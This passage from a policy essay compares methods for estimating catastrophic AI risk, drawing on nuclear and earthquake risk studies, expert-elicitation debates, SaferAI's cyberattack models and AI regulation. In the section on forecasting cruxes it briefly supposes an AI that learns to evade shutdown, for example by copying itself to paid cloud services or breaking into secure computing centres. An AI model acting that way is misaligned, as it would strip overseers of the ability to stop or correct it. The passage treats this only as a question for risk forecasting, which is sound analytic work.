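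In SaferAI's cyberattack models, the cause of the added risk varies by scenario. Jackson and colleagues list greater ability, a faster pace of attack and lower barriers for newcomers. The British agency described the new attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, which fits a faster pace and lower barriers better than greater ability. The Japanese figures can't confirm this, because they are counts of breaches, not attempts. An eightfold rise in breaches could mean eight times as many attempts, or four times as many with twice the success rate. The reports also cover many kinds of attack, whereas each of SaferAI's models covers one. They don't give the damage in money, which the models estimate.

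Attributing breaches to AI is also difficult. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but an intruder who used an AI agent may leave the same traces as one who didn't. Some of the increase might come from a newly discovered flaw in popular software that criminals would have exploited even without AI.

Changes in reporting could also distort the result. If the news made victims more alert, so that they reported a fifth of breaches in the spring and two-fifths in October, an eightfold rise in reports would reflect only a fourfold rise in breaches. If firms overwhelmed by attacks reported a smaller share of them, the true rise would be more than eightfold.

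A proper test needs a forecast made in advance that is more specific than "more attacks". It would have to specify the country, the type of attack, the period, the AI available to attackers and who will count the attacks. For example, an analyst might have predicted 150 to 250 reports a month in Japan if attackers' tools stayed the same, and 300 to 900 if cheap AI agents became common. The October figure would have counted against both predictions, and the analyst would have had to explain why the model was wrong.

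When a risk has no outcomes to count, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the model's internal behaviour, though a model can pass such checks and still be inaccurate. One check is a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers change one input at a time and see how the result changes. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, for example, ransoms make up about a fifth of the damage. Halving them lowers the total by only 10 per cent, while doubling the number of criminal groups doubles it, so better evidence about the number of groups would be more useful than better evidence about ransoms. Researchers can also check whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates.

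Another suggestion is to average several models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best because they can compare each forecast with the weather that followed. Models of AI catastrophe can't be weighted this way because there are no such results to compare them with, so their average could simply reflect the most popular assumptions.

### Totals, rankings and weak points

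Estimates of total risk have the worst record. The long history of reactors supports a world average near the NRC's benchmark. It contradicts the much lower estimates as averages, but it cannot show whether they are right for a single plant. NASA managers' figure for the Shuttle and banks' value at risk also turned out too low. Leaving out hazards and shared causes of failure usually makes totals too low, but other omissions can make them too high. Apostolakis notes that crews often bring an accident under control by improvising in ways no PRA includes. An AI company that compares an estimated total with a legal limit should therefore expect errors of a factor of ten or more, even for cyberattacks, and should leave a margin large enough to cover them.

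Rankings of risks are more dependable than estimates of their frequency, as long as the assessors use similar methods. The ASSURANCE teams could disagree about how often a pipe would burst and still agree that a burst was among the main dangers. Some of that agreement may come from shared data and habits, so a ranking deserves more trust when the teams worked from different sources. A ranking also can't reveal a danger that every team left out.

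PRA has worked best at finding weak points, such as the two Shuttle power-unit scenarios missing from NASA's critical items list. But nobody seems to have counted its misses as carefully as its successes. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all its feedwater after 12 equipment failures and an operator's mistake. Devanney complains that the event tree the NRC drew afterwards reduced the 12 failures to three and left out the mistake. He offers to bet $10,000 at even odds that the next significant release of radioactivity will follow a path missing from the plant's PRA.

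He might win the bet, because engineers had a chance to block the paths that analysts found. Losing would reflect worse on PRA, because it would mean that a plant had known about a path and left it open. For AI misuse, too, a single path is much easier to check than an estimate of total risk. If a risk model identifies stolen passwords as the easiest way into a company's network, the company's security staff can test that path within days.

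## Whether published estimates show experts where they disagree

Advocates of quantitative risk assessment often argue that even a wrong estimate is worth publishing, because critics can then point to the number they dispute. Reviewers did this with the Reactor Safety Study, and analysts later filled many of the gaps the reviewers had found. But a published total may hide a disagreement, and experts may reject a calculation even if they accept every number in it.

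### Equal totals, different reasons

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each multiply three factors and get a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI helps someone carry out a particular attack next year.

| Factor | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| The AI gives it useful help | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The attack then succeeds | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **0.001** | **0.001** |

Anna and Ben disagree tenfold on two factors, but the disagreements cancel out, so anyone who saw only their totals would think they agreed. The disagreements would no longer cancel out if, for example, a new AI model raised the chance of success to 0.5, because Anna's total would rise to 0.05 and Ben's only to 0.005. The factors also show what evidence to look for. Ten years without an attempt would have a probability of about 11 per cent on Anna's figures and about 82 per cent on Ben's.

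Two other experts, Carla and David, accept all three of Anna's factors but not the model. Carla thinks a group that fails will try again, perhaps ten times in a year. This raises the chance that one of its attacks succeeds to nearly 0.1, and her total to about 1 in 100. David thinks the police would catch nine groups in ten before they attacked, so his total is 1 in 10,000. Their totals differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, but a questionnaire covering only the three factors would show that they agree.

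People can also give different numbers without disagreeing about anything. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, and only one has a star. The other three might have stars too. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one *could* come up. CSET thinks uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance of this kind, and suggests reporting both figures, as "belief" and "plausibility".

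### Two earthquake studies of the same reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran into these problems in the 1980s, when it tried to estimate how often earthquakes would shake the reactors east of the Rocky Mountains. Large earthquakes are so rare there that scientists did not know what caused them or where to expect more. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard from expert opinion, and recommended that the industry do its own study for comparison. The utilities gave that job to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI).

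| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor sites | 69 | 56 |
| Who judged where and how often earthquakes happen | 11 experts, individually | Six teams of experts |
| Who judged how strongly the ground would shake | Five experts | The analysts, who weighted three models |

Both studies came out in 1989. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, report that the mean estimates for most sites differed significantly, while the medians differed much less. A few very high answers may have caused this, because they can raise a mean a long way without moving the median. Even in Livermore's revised figures for the Arkansas plant, the median chance of shaking above 15 per cent of the acceleration of gravity (0.15g) was about 1 in 18,000 a year, but the mean was about 1 in 5,000.

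Investigators ran both studies' computer programs with identical inputs and got similar results, so the programs did not cause the difference between the studies' estimates. According to the Department of Energy's *Basis For Recommendations* (1992), Livermore's results were extremely sensitive to the answers of one person, ground-motion expert 5, particularly for plants built on rock. Reviewers quoted in *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991* questioned how this expert had adapted data from western earthquakes to the East, and whether the resulting model fitted the eastern records.

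A critic whose objection appears in *Part A Comments*, part of the same government standard, calculated that including expert 5 raised the department's figure for peak ground acceleration by 25 to 40 per cent. At the Arkansas plant, shaking a third stronger is about half as likely, so an increase of this size is equivalent to roughly doubling the estimated frequency of shaking at a given strength. The department kept expert 5 in for the time being, partly because a cautious figure was less likely to need raising later. But if the figure implied major upgrades to an existing building, engineers were also to repeat the calculation without expert 5, so that a decision-maker could see how much depended on one disputed opinion.

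Livermore had also asked some of its questions badly. Its experts described earthquakes with the Gutenberg–Richter relation,

log₁₀ N = a − bm,

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. Livermore asked for a and b and for the uncertainty in each. Suppose an expert thinks a lies between 2.2 and 3.8 and b between 0.8 and 1.2. If a computer combines these values freely, an earthquake of magnitude 6 could come anywhere from once in 10 years to once in 100,000. But suppose the expert also knows that the area has an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more about once in ten years. A high a is then possible only with a high b, and the range for magnitude 6 shrinks to between once in 400 years and once in 2,500.

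In 1992 and 1993 Livermore went back to its experts. This time it interviewed them individually, showed them the earthquake record beside their old answers, and asked how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* reports that the experts' uncertainty fell sharply while their preferred values hardly changed. With new ground-motion answers as well, the mean estimate for shaking of 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site, and came closer to EPRI's.

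Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the way Livermore asked its questions. The experts may have felt some pressure to move towards EPRI's lower figures, but this can't explain much of the change if their preferred values stayed the same. Budnitz and colleagues concede, however, that nobody ever fully explained the difference between the two studies, which investigators had compared in detail at only a few sites.

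### The SSHAC procedure

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI responded in 1993 by setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Robert Budnitz, who had helped review the Reactor Safety Study, chaired it, and Apostolakis was one of its seven members. The committee decided not to rule on which study was right. It concluded that procedure caused more of the trouble than earth science did, and wrote guidelines for running expert panels.

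Under these guidelines, a facilitator leads the panel and takes responsibility for the combined result. Panel members must act as evaluators and weigh all the models, even if they invented one of them. They discuss the structure of the models before any numbers, and a listener must be able to explain a colleague's reasoning back to them, even without agreeing with it. The facilitator tries to find out whether two people disagree about a theory, a set of data or the value of a parameter, or have misunderstood each other. After one trial workshop, a participant said it was "astonishing how much everyone now agrees."

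Some of that agreement came from asking a better question. The experts gave diverse answers when the organisers asked for the single best model of ground motion, but remarkably similar ones when asked how much weight each model deserved. Two experts can hardly disagree and still name different best models, for example if one gives two models weights of 40 and 35 per cent and the other gives them 35 and 40.

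The committee also tried to improve on the expert panels used for NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 successor to the Reactor Safety Study. It took much of its procedure from those panels, including training experts before questioning them and documenting the results. But NUREG-1150's method gave every expert's probabilities equal weight, whatever the reasons behind them. Budnitz and colleagues describe two experts whose curves differ because one considers a piece of evidence irrelevant. An equal average falls halfway between the two curves at every point. A facilitator who has studied the arguments might conclude that the evidence matters for some values and not for others, and draw a combined curve to match. The facilitator must then publish both original curves and the arguments so that readers can judge the result.

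This gives the facilitator a lot of power, most obviously over outliers. One expert in an earlier study was certain of earthquakes of the highest possible intensity throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that opinion a fifth of the total weight. The committee wanted the panel to represent all informed scientists, so an opinion that only one in a hundred of them would share should count for a hundredth.

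The weight given to an outlier can largely determine the combined estimate. If the outlier says 1 in 100 and the other four experts say 1 in 100,000, the average is about 1 in 500 with equal weights and about 1 in 9,000 if the outlier gets a weight of one-hundredth. The committee defined an outlier as an expert who can't defend an opinion with data or reasoning, and its rule is sensible for such an expert. But an expert who disagrees with the rest of the panel is occasionally right, and someone who sees only the combined figure of 1 in 9,000 can't tell that anyone on the panel was seriously worried.

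Some people objected to averaging opinions at all. A public comment on a proposed NRC rule for reactor siting complained that both earthquake studies had "manipulated statistically" what were really expert opinions. Cost is another drawback. Budnitz and colleagues expected the most important studies to cost a million dollars or more, so the guidelines define four levels of study, and only the most elaborate requires a formal panel. For most questions, they thought one competent analyst could review the literature and consult colleagues.

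### People worried and unworried about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project to find the sources of disagreement about AI, described in its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls.

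| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11, of whom nine were superforecasters | 11, all specialists |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Neither group persuaded the other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave a reason from outside the project, the attention that governments and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. (The gap says little about experts in general, because the institute chose people who disagreed. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, had also suggested some of the concerned participants.)

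The institute asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. Suppose Ella and Frank agree that the risk is 30 per cent if AI learns to evade shutdown by 2030, and 2 per cent if it doesn't. Ella thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will learn this and Frank thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, so their overall estimates are 24.4 and 3.4 per cent. Once they knew in 2030 whether it had happened, they would both put the risk at either 30 or 2 per cent.

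One of the best cruxes for the real participants was whether METR, the AI evaluation group, would find before 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities to act on its own. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about a twentieth. Even this question was open to interpretation. One criterion was that the AI could avoid being switched off, and a reader pointed out that this might mean copying itself to several cloud services that it pays for, or the much harder task of breaking into secure computing centres.

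Most of the disagreement concerned the longer term. The groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while concerned participants reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

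The two groups were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Readers who knew only the final estimates for 2100, which differed by a factor of more than 150, might have concluded that one group thought AI was safe. Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 per cent chance of most people dying than to a 25 per cent chance.

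The project therefore located the disagreement but hardly reduced it, which is not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents, about 34 per cent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, could reasonably cite the deadlock as evidence. But the list of four disagreements is useful even to a government that ignores both estimates, because research might settle one of the disagreements.

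The institute's later work gives some reason to doubt that events will do this quickly. In September 2025 it checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament and found that specialists and superforecasters had both badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had put the probability of benchmark results that later occurred at only 9.7 per cent, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so these errors lend little support to the concerned group, even though the sceptics were mostly superforecasters.

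In November 2025 the institute published forecasts from a panel of AI experts. On average, they gave a 23 per cent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030 and 28 per cent to slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, do years of research in days or weeks, outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. Two experts who both answered 23 per cent would seem to agree, like Anna and Ben, even if one doubted the novels and the other doubted the cures. A critic objected that answers to such a question depend on its wording, and pointed out that rewording had changed people's estimates in a survey of existential risk that the institute published in 2023.

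Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues that policy debates need a reference set of probabilities so that people can say whether they are more or less worried than the experts, and why. He is probably right that probabilities are a better start than the labels "concerned" and "sceptical". But finding out why two people differ requires asking about the intermediate steps behind their estimates, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

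### Asking about the parts or the whole

When SaferAI's researchers published their cyberattack models, they invited criticism, hoping to start the kind of improvement that followed the Reactor Safety Study. SaferAI had asked experts about each step of an attack separately. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, guessed that the final estimate would be more accurate if SaferAI instead described the AI to experts and asked how much damage it would do in a year. He thought this was especially clear when experts knew more about the AI than its test scores, which he considered a poor guide to the likely impact of an advanced model such as Mythos Preview.

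He supported asking experts to explain their answers, with calculations if they liked, so that others could check them. But he thought modelling achieved much more for reactors than for cybercrime, where the model mainly multiplies a few guesses. The multiplication also leaves out how criminals respond to profits and how victims respond to losses.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to think about, and that it was also easier to reach a consensus on them. They cited a textbook on elicitation, *Uncertain Judgments*, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 that favoured breaking questions up. They admitted that these studies were old and might not apply to AI, and that errors in combining the answers could cancel out the benefit. They also wanted to know which steps contributed most to the risk, which a single total can't show. They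 were already working on adding other evidence to the two sets of test scores, such as more realistic simulations and incident records.

Roger thought consensus was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree about the model. Carla and David are an example. An organiser who puts the agreed answers into their own model, he said, "hides the massive uncertainty" about whether that model is right. He wanted questions broad enough to bring out any disagreement about the total.

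SaferAI's researchers answered that experts may give different totals because they are imagining different attacks, such as one on a hospital and one on a small shop. Narrow questions get everyone to judge the same scenario, so any remaining differences reflect real disagreement. The researchers conceded that varied interpretations might be an advantage, because averaging the resulting estimates would cover more possibilities, as in the "wisdom of crowds". They had no good counterargument and had not tested the idea.

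The two sides also disagreed about which omissions matter most. SaferAI's researchers named the assumption that the factors are independent, but Roger was more worried about considerations that could each massively change the total. His examples included drastic action by governments once losses became obvious, new kinds of attack, and defenders using AI to find flaws in their own software faster than companies could fix them. An expert who is asked to estimate the total can take all of these into account, at least roughly. SaferAI's researchers agreed that the biggest weakness of their models was probably their fixed view of the world, but doubted that experts would handle such effects better in their heads.

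By the end, they had agreed that narrow answers could be useful evidence and that combining them was a problem. Roger thought most of the difficulty lay in building the model, and that practice at asking narrow questions would help little with that. SaferAI's researchers hoped to use both methods and to correct the detailed models with the direct estimates. So far they had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

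The earthquake studies support both sides. Livermore's narrow questions about a and b produced absurd ranges because experts could judge the two quantities only together. Livermore fixed this by asking how many earthquakes of a given size to expect, which experts could compare with a historical record, rather than by asking for the total hazard at each reactor. The best level of detail for a question may be the one at which experts can check their answers against experience.

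An experiment could show which method is more accurate. Researchers might randomly assign 60 security experts to two groups. One group would estimate totals that someone will count within a year, such as the number of ransomware cases reported to a named agency. The other would estimate the factors behind each total, which the researchers would multiply in a model fixed in advance. Both groups would receive the same information about the AI tools available. The researchers would need perhaps 30 totals, from different countries and types of crime, because with fewer, one large surprise could make either method look good by luck. If the direct estimates were closer on average, Roger would be right.

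The same experiment could test SaferAI's explanation for differing totals. Half of the people estimating totals would get a one-line question, and the other half would get a full description of the attacker, the target and the method. If answers to the full description were much more alike, many people given the one-line question had been imagining different attacks. Organisers could then solve the problem with a better description instead of breaking up the question.

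Hidden disagreement about the model is much easier to find, and doing so doesn't take a year. After experts have estimated the factors, the organiser shows each of them the total that follows from their own answers and asks whether they believe it. Carla and David would both see 1 in 1,000, but Carla would reply 1 in 100 and David 1 in 10,000. The organiser would learn from their reasons what the model had left out. Asking this extra question would have added little to the cost of SaferAI's ransomware panel.

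### Learning from rival models

Another way to deal with disagreement about a model is to build several. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus in favour of this among the experts at their workshop. One reason is that different decisions need different models. A regulator who wants to know whether a risk has crossed a limit needs a model that is clear about cases near that limit, while a company choosing between safeguards needs one that traces how each would reduce harm. The other reason is that when rival models give different answers, comparing them shows which assumptions matter.

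Suppose analysts build four models of the same kind of cybercrime, and the models differ only in whether attackers and defenders react to events. The figures are invented.

| Annual damage | Defences stay the same | Defences improve |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' effort stays the same | $100 million | $80 million |
| Attackers try harder when crime pays | $400 million | $120 million |

Whether attackers respond to profit makes a fourfold difference if defences stay the same, but only a 1.5-fold difference if defences improve. The bottom row shows that defences matter a great deal if attackers respond to profit, while an analyst who used only the top row would conclude that they hardly matter. Evidence about how criminals react should therefore come first. Researchers can now investigate Roger's objection.

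The comparison is easy to interpret because the models differ in only two ways, whereas competing models in practice usually differ in many. SaferAI's models follow an attack step by step and hold defences constant. Jackson and others have proposed an alternative that uses a network of causes and effects, includes defences as a variable, and is meant to show whether the overall threat has crossed a limit. If the two gave different figures for ransomware, the reason could be the treatment of defences, the experts consulted, the definition of damage or several other things. The workshop's participants saw such comparisons as a challenge in their own right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that modelling teams share some components, such as a list of an attacker's steps, which cybersecurity already has in MITRE ATT&CK.

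The same difficulty arose in the two earthquake studies, where the most progress came from changing one thing at a time. Running identical inputs through both programs ruled out the programs as the source of the disagreement, and removing expert 5 showed how much the results depended on one person. AI modellers could plan such tests from the start by agreeing to run each other's inputs.

### What to publish

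If analysts want critics to find the real disagreement, they need to publish the value and source of each input along with the total and range. SaferAI did this for its ransomware baseline, so a reader can see that its figure for the average ransom may be about five times too high. Analysts should also publish the experts' reasons, because two experts may choose the same number for incompatible reasons, and readers can sometimes tell from the reasons that an expert misread the question.

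Other people must also be able to challenge the model's structure, ideally by running the model with different assumptions. Budnitz and colleagues recommend two tiers of documentation for earthquake studies, with computer files for specialists in the second tier. For biological weapons, some details would help attackers, and Jackson and colleagues expect that AI developers will need to disclose different amounts of detail to different readers.

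Finally, dissenting estimates should appear separately, next to the combined figure, and be labeled so that readers can see how the figure changes without them. A number can replace the expert's name. Reviewers needed only the label "Expert 5" to test that person's influence on Livermore's results, and a number may make it easier for employees to disagree with their company. Anthropic, for example, has said that its staff have no consensus on how likely automated research is to cause a catastrophe. If it published their individual estimates under numbers, with the factors and reasons behind each, outsiders could see whether they disagree about how fast the research would go or about what would happen next.

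## Who sets the acceptable level of risk and who checks the estimate

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory, had told her he would have stopped if the chance was more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, denied in 1976 that there had been any such probability and called ignition "simply impossible". AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* gives both accounts and concludes that Compton probably accepted the risk, because he never disputed Buck's article before he died in 1962. His silence is weak evidence, and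 Buck may have misunderstood him.

Even if Bethe was right about the physics, his objection concerns only the estimate. Better calculations could have lowered the estimate, but not shown that three in a million was the right limit. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Someone who also counted future generations would have wanted a much lower limit, while someone who expected Germany to build a bomb first might have accepted a higher one. The people who would have died had no say in the limit because the project was secret.

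Physicists faced this question in 1999, when newspapers reported fears that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's committee calculated upper bounds on the probability, from 1 in 100,000 down to 2 in 100 billion depending on the assumptions. The committee called this "a comfortable margin of error" in its first draft, but declined in the final version to say what risk was acceptable. A second group, whose report CERN published, called its own bound of 2 in 100 million "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent replied that this still meant an average of 120 deaths, and that nobody would approve a collider certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of 1 in a quadrillion a year, and wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help agree on such limits well in advance.

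### Three proposals for AI

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits the probability or expected size of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. It recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds instead. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a risk model to find the level of ability that would exceed it. The company tests its models against a capability threshold based partly on that level. People would then argue about the acceptable risk before a company had a finished model that it was eager to sell.

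Other industries offer limited guidance on what level of risk to accept. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, but Koessler and colleagues suspect that the regulators copied this figure from one another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "risk tolerance" and translates it into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold is for danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and the other is for safeguards, such as how often users get around a model's filters. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. A developer that cannot provide the safeguards has to stop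 development until it can. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, and companies to publish their own until regulators do so. They concede that linking a test score to a probability of harm is still difficult.

They also describe the risk tolerance as a budget that a company can divide among its models' abilities. A company that wanted better coding skills might accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other dangers. But this would also change who bears the risk, and the people affected might not agree to it.

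A third proposal concerns how to estimate whether a risk has crossed a threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks, which they illustrate with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Suppose that losses from phishing depend on two things, with these invented probabilities:

| AI writes convincing messages | Email filters are weak | Chance that losses exceed the limit |
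|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
| No | No | 2% |

If analysts start with a 60 per cent chance of convincing messages and a 30 per cent chance of weak filters, the network gives a 15 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. A test that shows the AI's messages are convincing raises this to 22 per cent. If analysts instead learn only that losses have exceeded the limit, the chance that the filters were weak rises from 30 to 68 per cent.

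The table has four rows because it has two yes-or-no causes. With ten causes it would need 1,024 rows, and someone would have to find or estimate a probability for each. Standard networks also can't represent a loop in which losses lead firms to buy better filters, which reduce losses. Someone still has to set the limit. The sample threshold in the phishing paper includes "a rapid or dramatic shift" in threats, and Jackson and her co-authors admit that this threshold has some of the faults they criticise in companies' thresholds.

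### From a yearly limit to one model

Suppose a government adopts the limit from Campos and colleagues' example, under which AI may add at most a 1 per cent chance a year of a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. To apply this limit to one model, officials have to divide the allowed risk among models. The other figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Limit per year | What someone has to decide |
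|---|---|---|
| All AI models together | 1% | How much harm AI's benefits justify |
| Hold back half for unforeseen attacks | 0.5% | How cautious to be |
| Divide among five companies | 0.1% each | Whether bigger companies get bigger shares |
| Divide between a company's two models | 0.05% each | Which model matters more |

A risk model then estimates how much risk a new AI model would add, depending on its score on a hacking test. In this example, strict safeguards stop nine attacks in ten.

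| Test score | Added risk per year, basic safeguards | Added risk per year, strict safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

The limit for one model is 0.05 per cent. A company could therefore release a model with basic safeguards if it scores 40 per cent, but would need strict safeguards if it scores 60 per cent. It could not release a model that scores 80 per cent until the safeguards stopped about 94 per cent of attacks.

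Experts can improve the second table, but the first contains political choices that they can't settle. The 1 per cent limit is political because the people who gain from AI are often not the ones harmed when it helps someone attack a hospital or bank. So is the way the limit is divided among companies. If a sixth company enters the market, the government has to shrink the other five shares, raise the total or keep the newcomer out.

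The second table is also the least certain part of the calculation. If its estimates are ten times too low, a model that scores 60 per cent would add 0.2 per cent a year, four times its limit, even with strict safeguards. The government could require a tenfold margin for error, but then even the model that scores 40 per cent would need strict safeguards.

Officials also have to decide what counts as added risk. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, a second one may add little risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if risk is counted this way, each company might behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so. Officials must also choose the period a risk limit covers. A yearly limit suits companies' planning, but it could leave out the risk from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most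 legitimacy to make these decisions, which companies now make implicitly whenever they release a model.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the EU has not specified how to calculate risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must model each large-scale risk and estimate its probability and severity, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Each company also writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

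Providers can choose whether to follow the Code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for such a disaster, whether 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Large developers choose their own thresholds, and they must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments.

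New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Jackson and colleagues' report on the expert workshop, it requires large developers to disclose how they address severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents.

| | Must a company estimate probability? | Must it use numbers? | Who sets the acceptable risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it signs | No, but it may | The company, with reasons |
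| California's SB 53 | Not explicitly | No, but it may | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not explicitly | No, but it may | The company |

### How estimates get bent

A company that calculates its own risk and needs the result to fall below a limit has a reason to aim low, and it can do so without lying. Suppose a risk model multiplies five factors, and the company sets each one 30 per cent below its analysts' best guess. Each value may be within the range that experts consider plausible, but the final estimate is 0.7⁵, or about a sixth, of what the best guesses would give. General Electric, which produced the tiny estimate for failed reactor shutdowns, also sold the reactors.

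Gil Gasiola and colleagues call one version of this "risk hacking", and are mainly concerned with companies that choose a calculation method to put a product in a less regulated category. The choice of unit can have a similar effect. A 1 in a million chance of serious harm per conversation sounds negligible, but a service with a billion conversations a year would cause about 1,000 such harms.

Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different outside assessors about different steps of an attack, so that each has less opportunity to steer the total estimate. Whoever designs the risk model and combines the answers could still steer it, so regulators may also need to make their own estimates.

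Some assessments are meant to reassure people. Leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission hoped the Reactor Safety Study would do this, and Brookhaven's director set up the collider committee after alarming news stories. Analysts may still get the right answer, as the collider physicists probably did, or report an unwelcome one, as the Reactor Safety Study did. But outsiders need to see how the analysts reached their answer to know whether the purpose affected it.

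Japan's nuclear regulation before the Fukushima accident is a warning about judging risk in words rather than numbers. The main safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which let serious problems persist while everyone formally complied with the rules. At Fukushima, a tsunami caused a long loss of all electrical power. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported that regulators had told plant owners they did not need to consider such a loss because its probability was small, and had then asked the owners to write the justification.

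The verbal rating "small" did not protect against biased judgement. A number doesn't either if people ignore it, as the plant's owner, TEPCO, ignored its own tsunami calculation. But that calculation at least left a record that investigators could compare with the plant's defences.

AI companies' vague thresholds have the same weakness. According to Jackson and Raman's phishing paper, OpenAI's 2023 draft framework had a more exact test. A model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity at important hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed the test for unknown reasons.

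One danger of numbers is that a biased estimate may look more scientific than a biased qualitative rating. But numbers are easier to check, provided the company publishes its inputs. A critic can replace the five low values in the example above and recalculate the total, but can't do the same with a rating of "low".

### Who estimates, audits and publishes

According to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, and send inspectors, while AI companies mainly govern themselves. The European and Californian rules narrow this gap but still let companies set the acceptable level of risk.

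| | American nuclear power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the acceptable risk | The NRC, through its safety goals and benchmarks | The company |
| Makes the estimate | The plant's owner, and sometimes the NRC as well | The company, if anyone |
| Checks it | NRC staff and an outside advisory committee with a shrinking role | Reviewers the company invites, and the EU's AI Office for models sold there |
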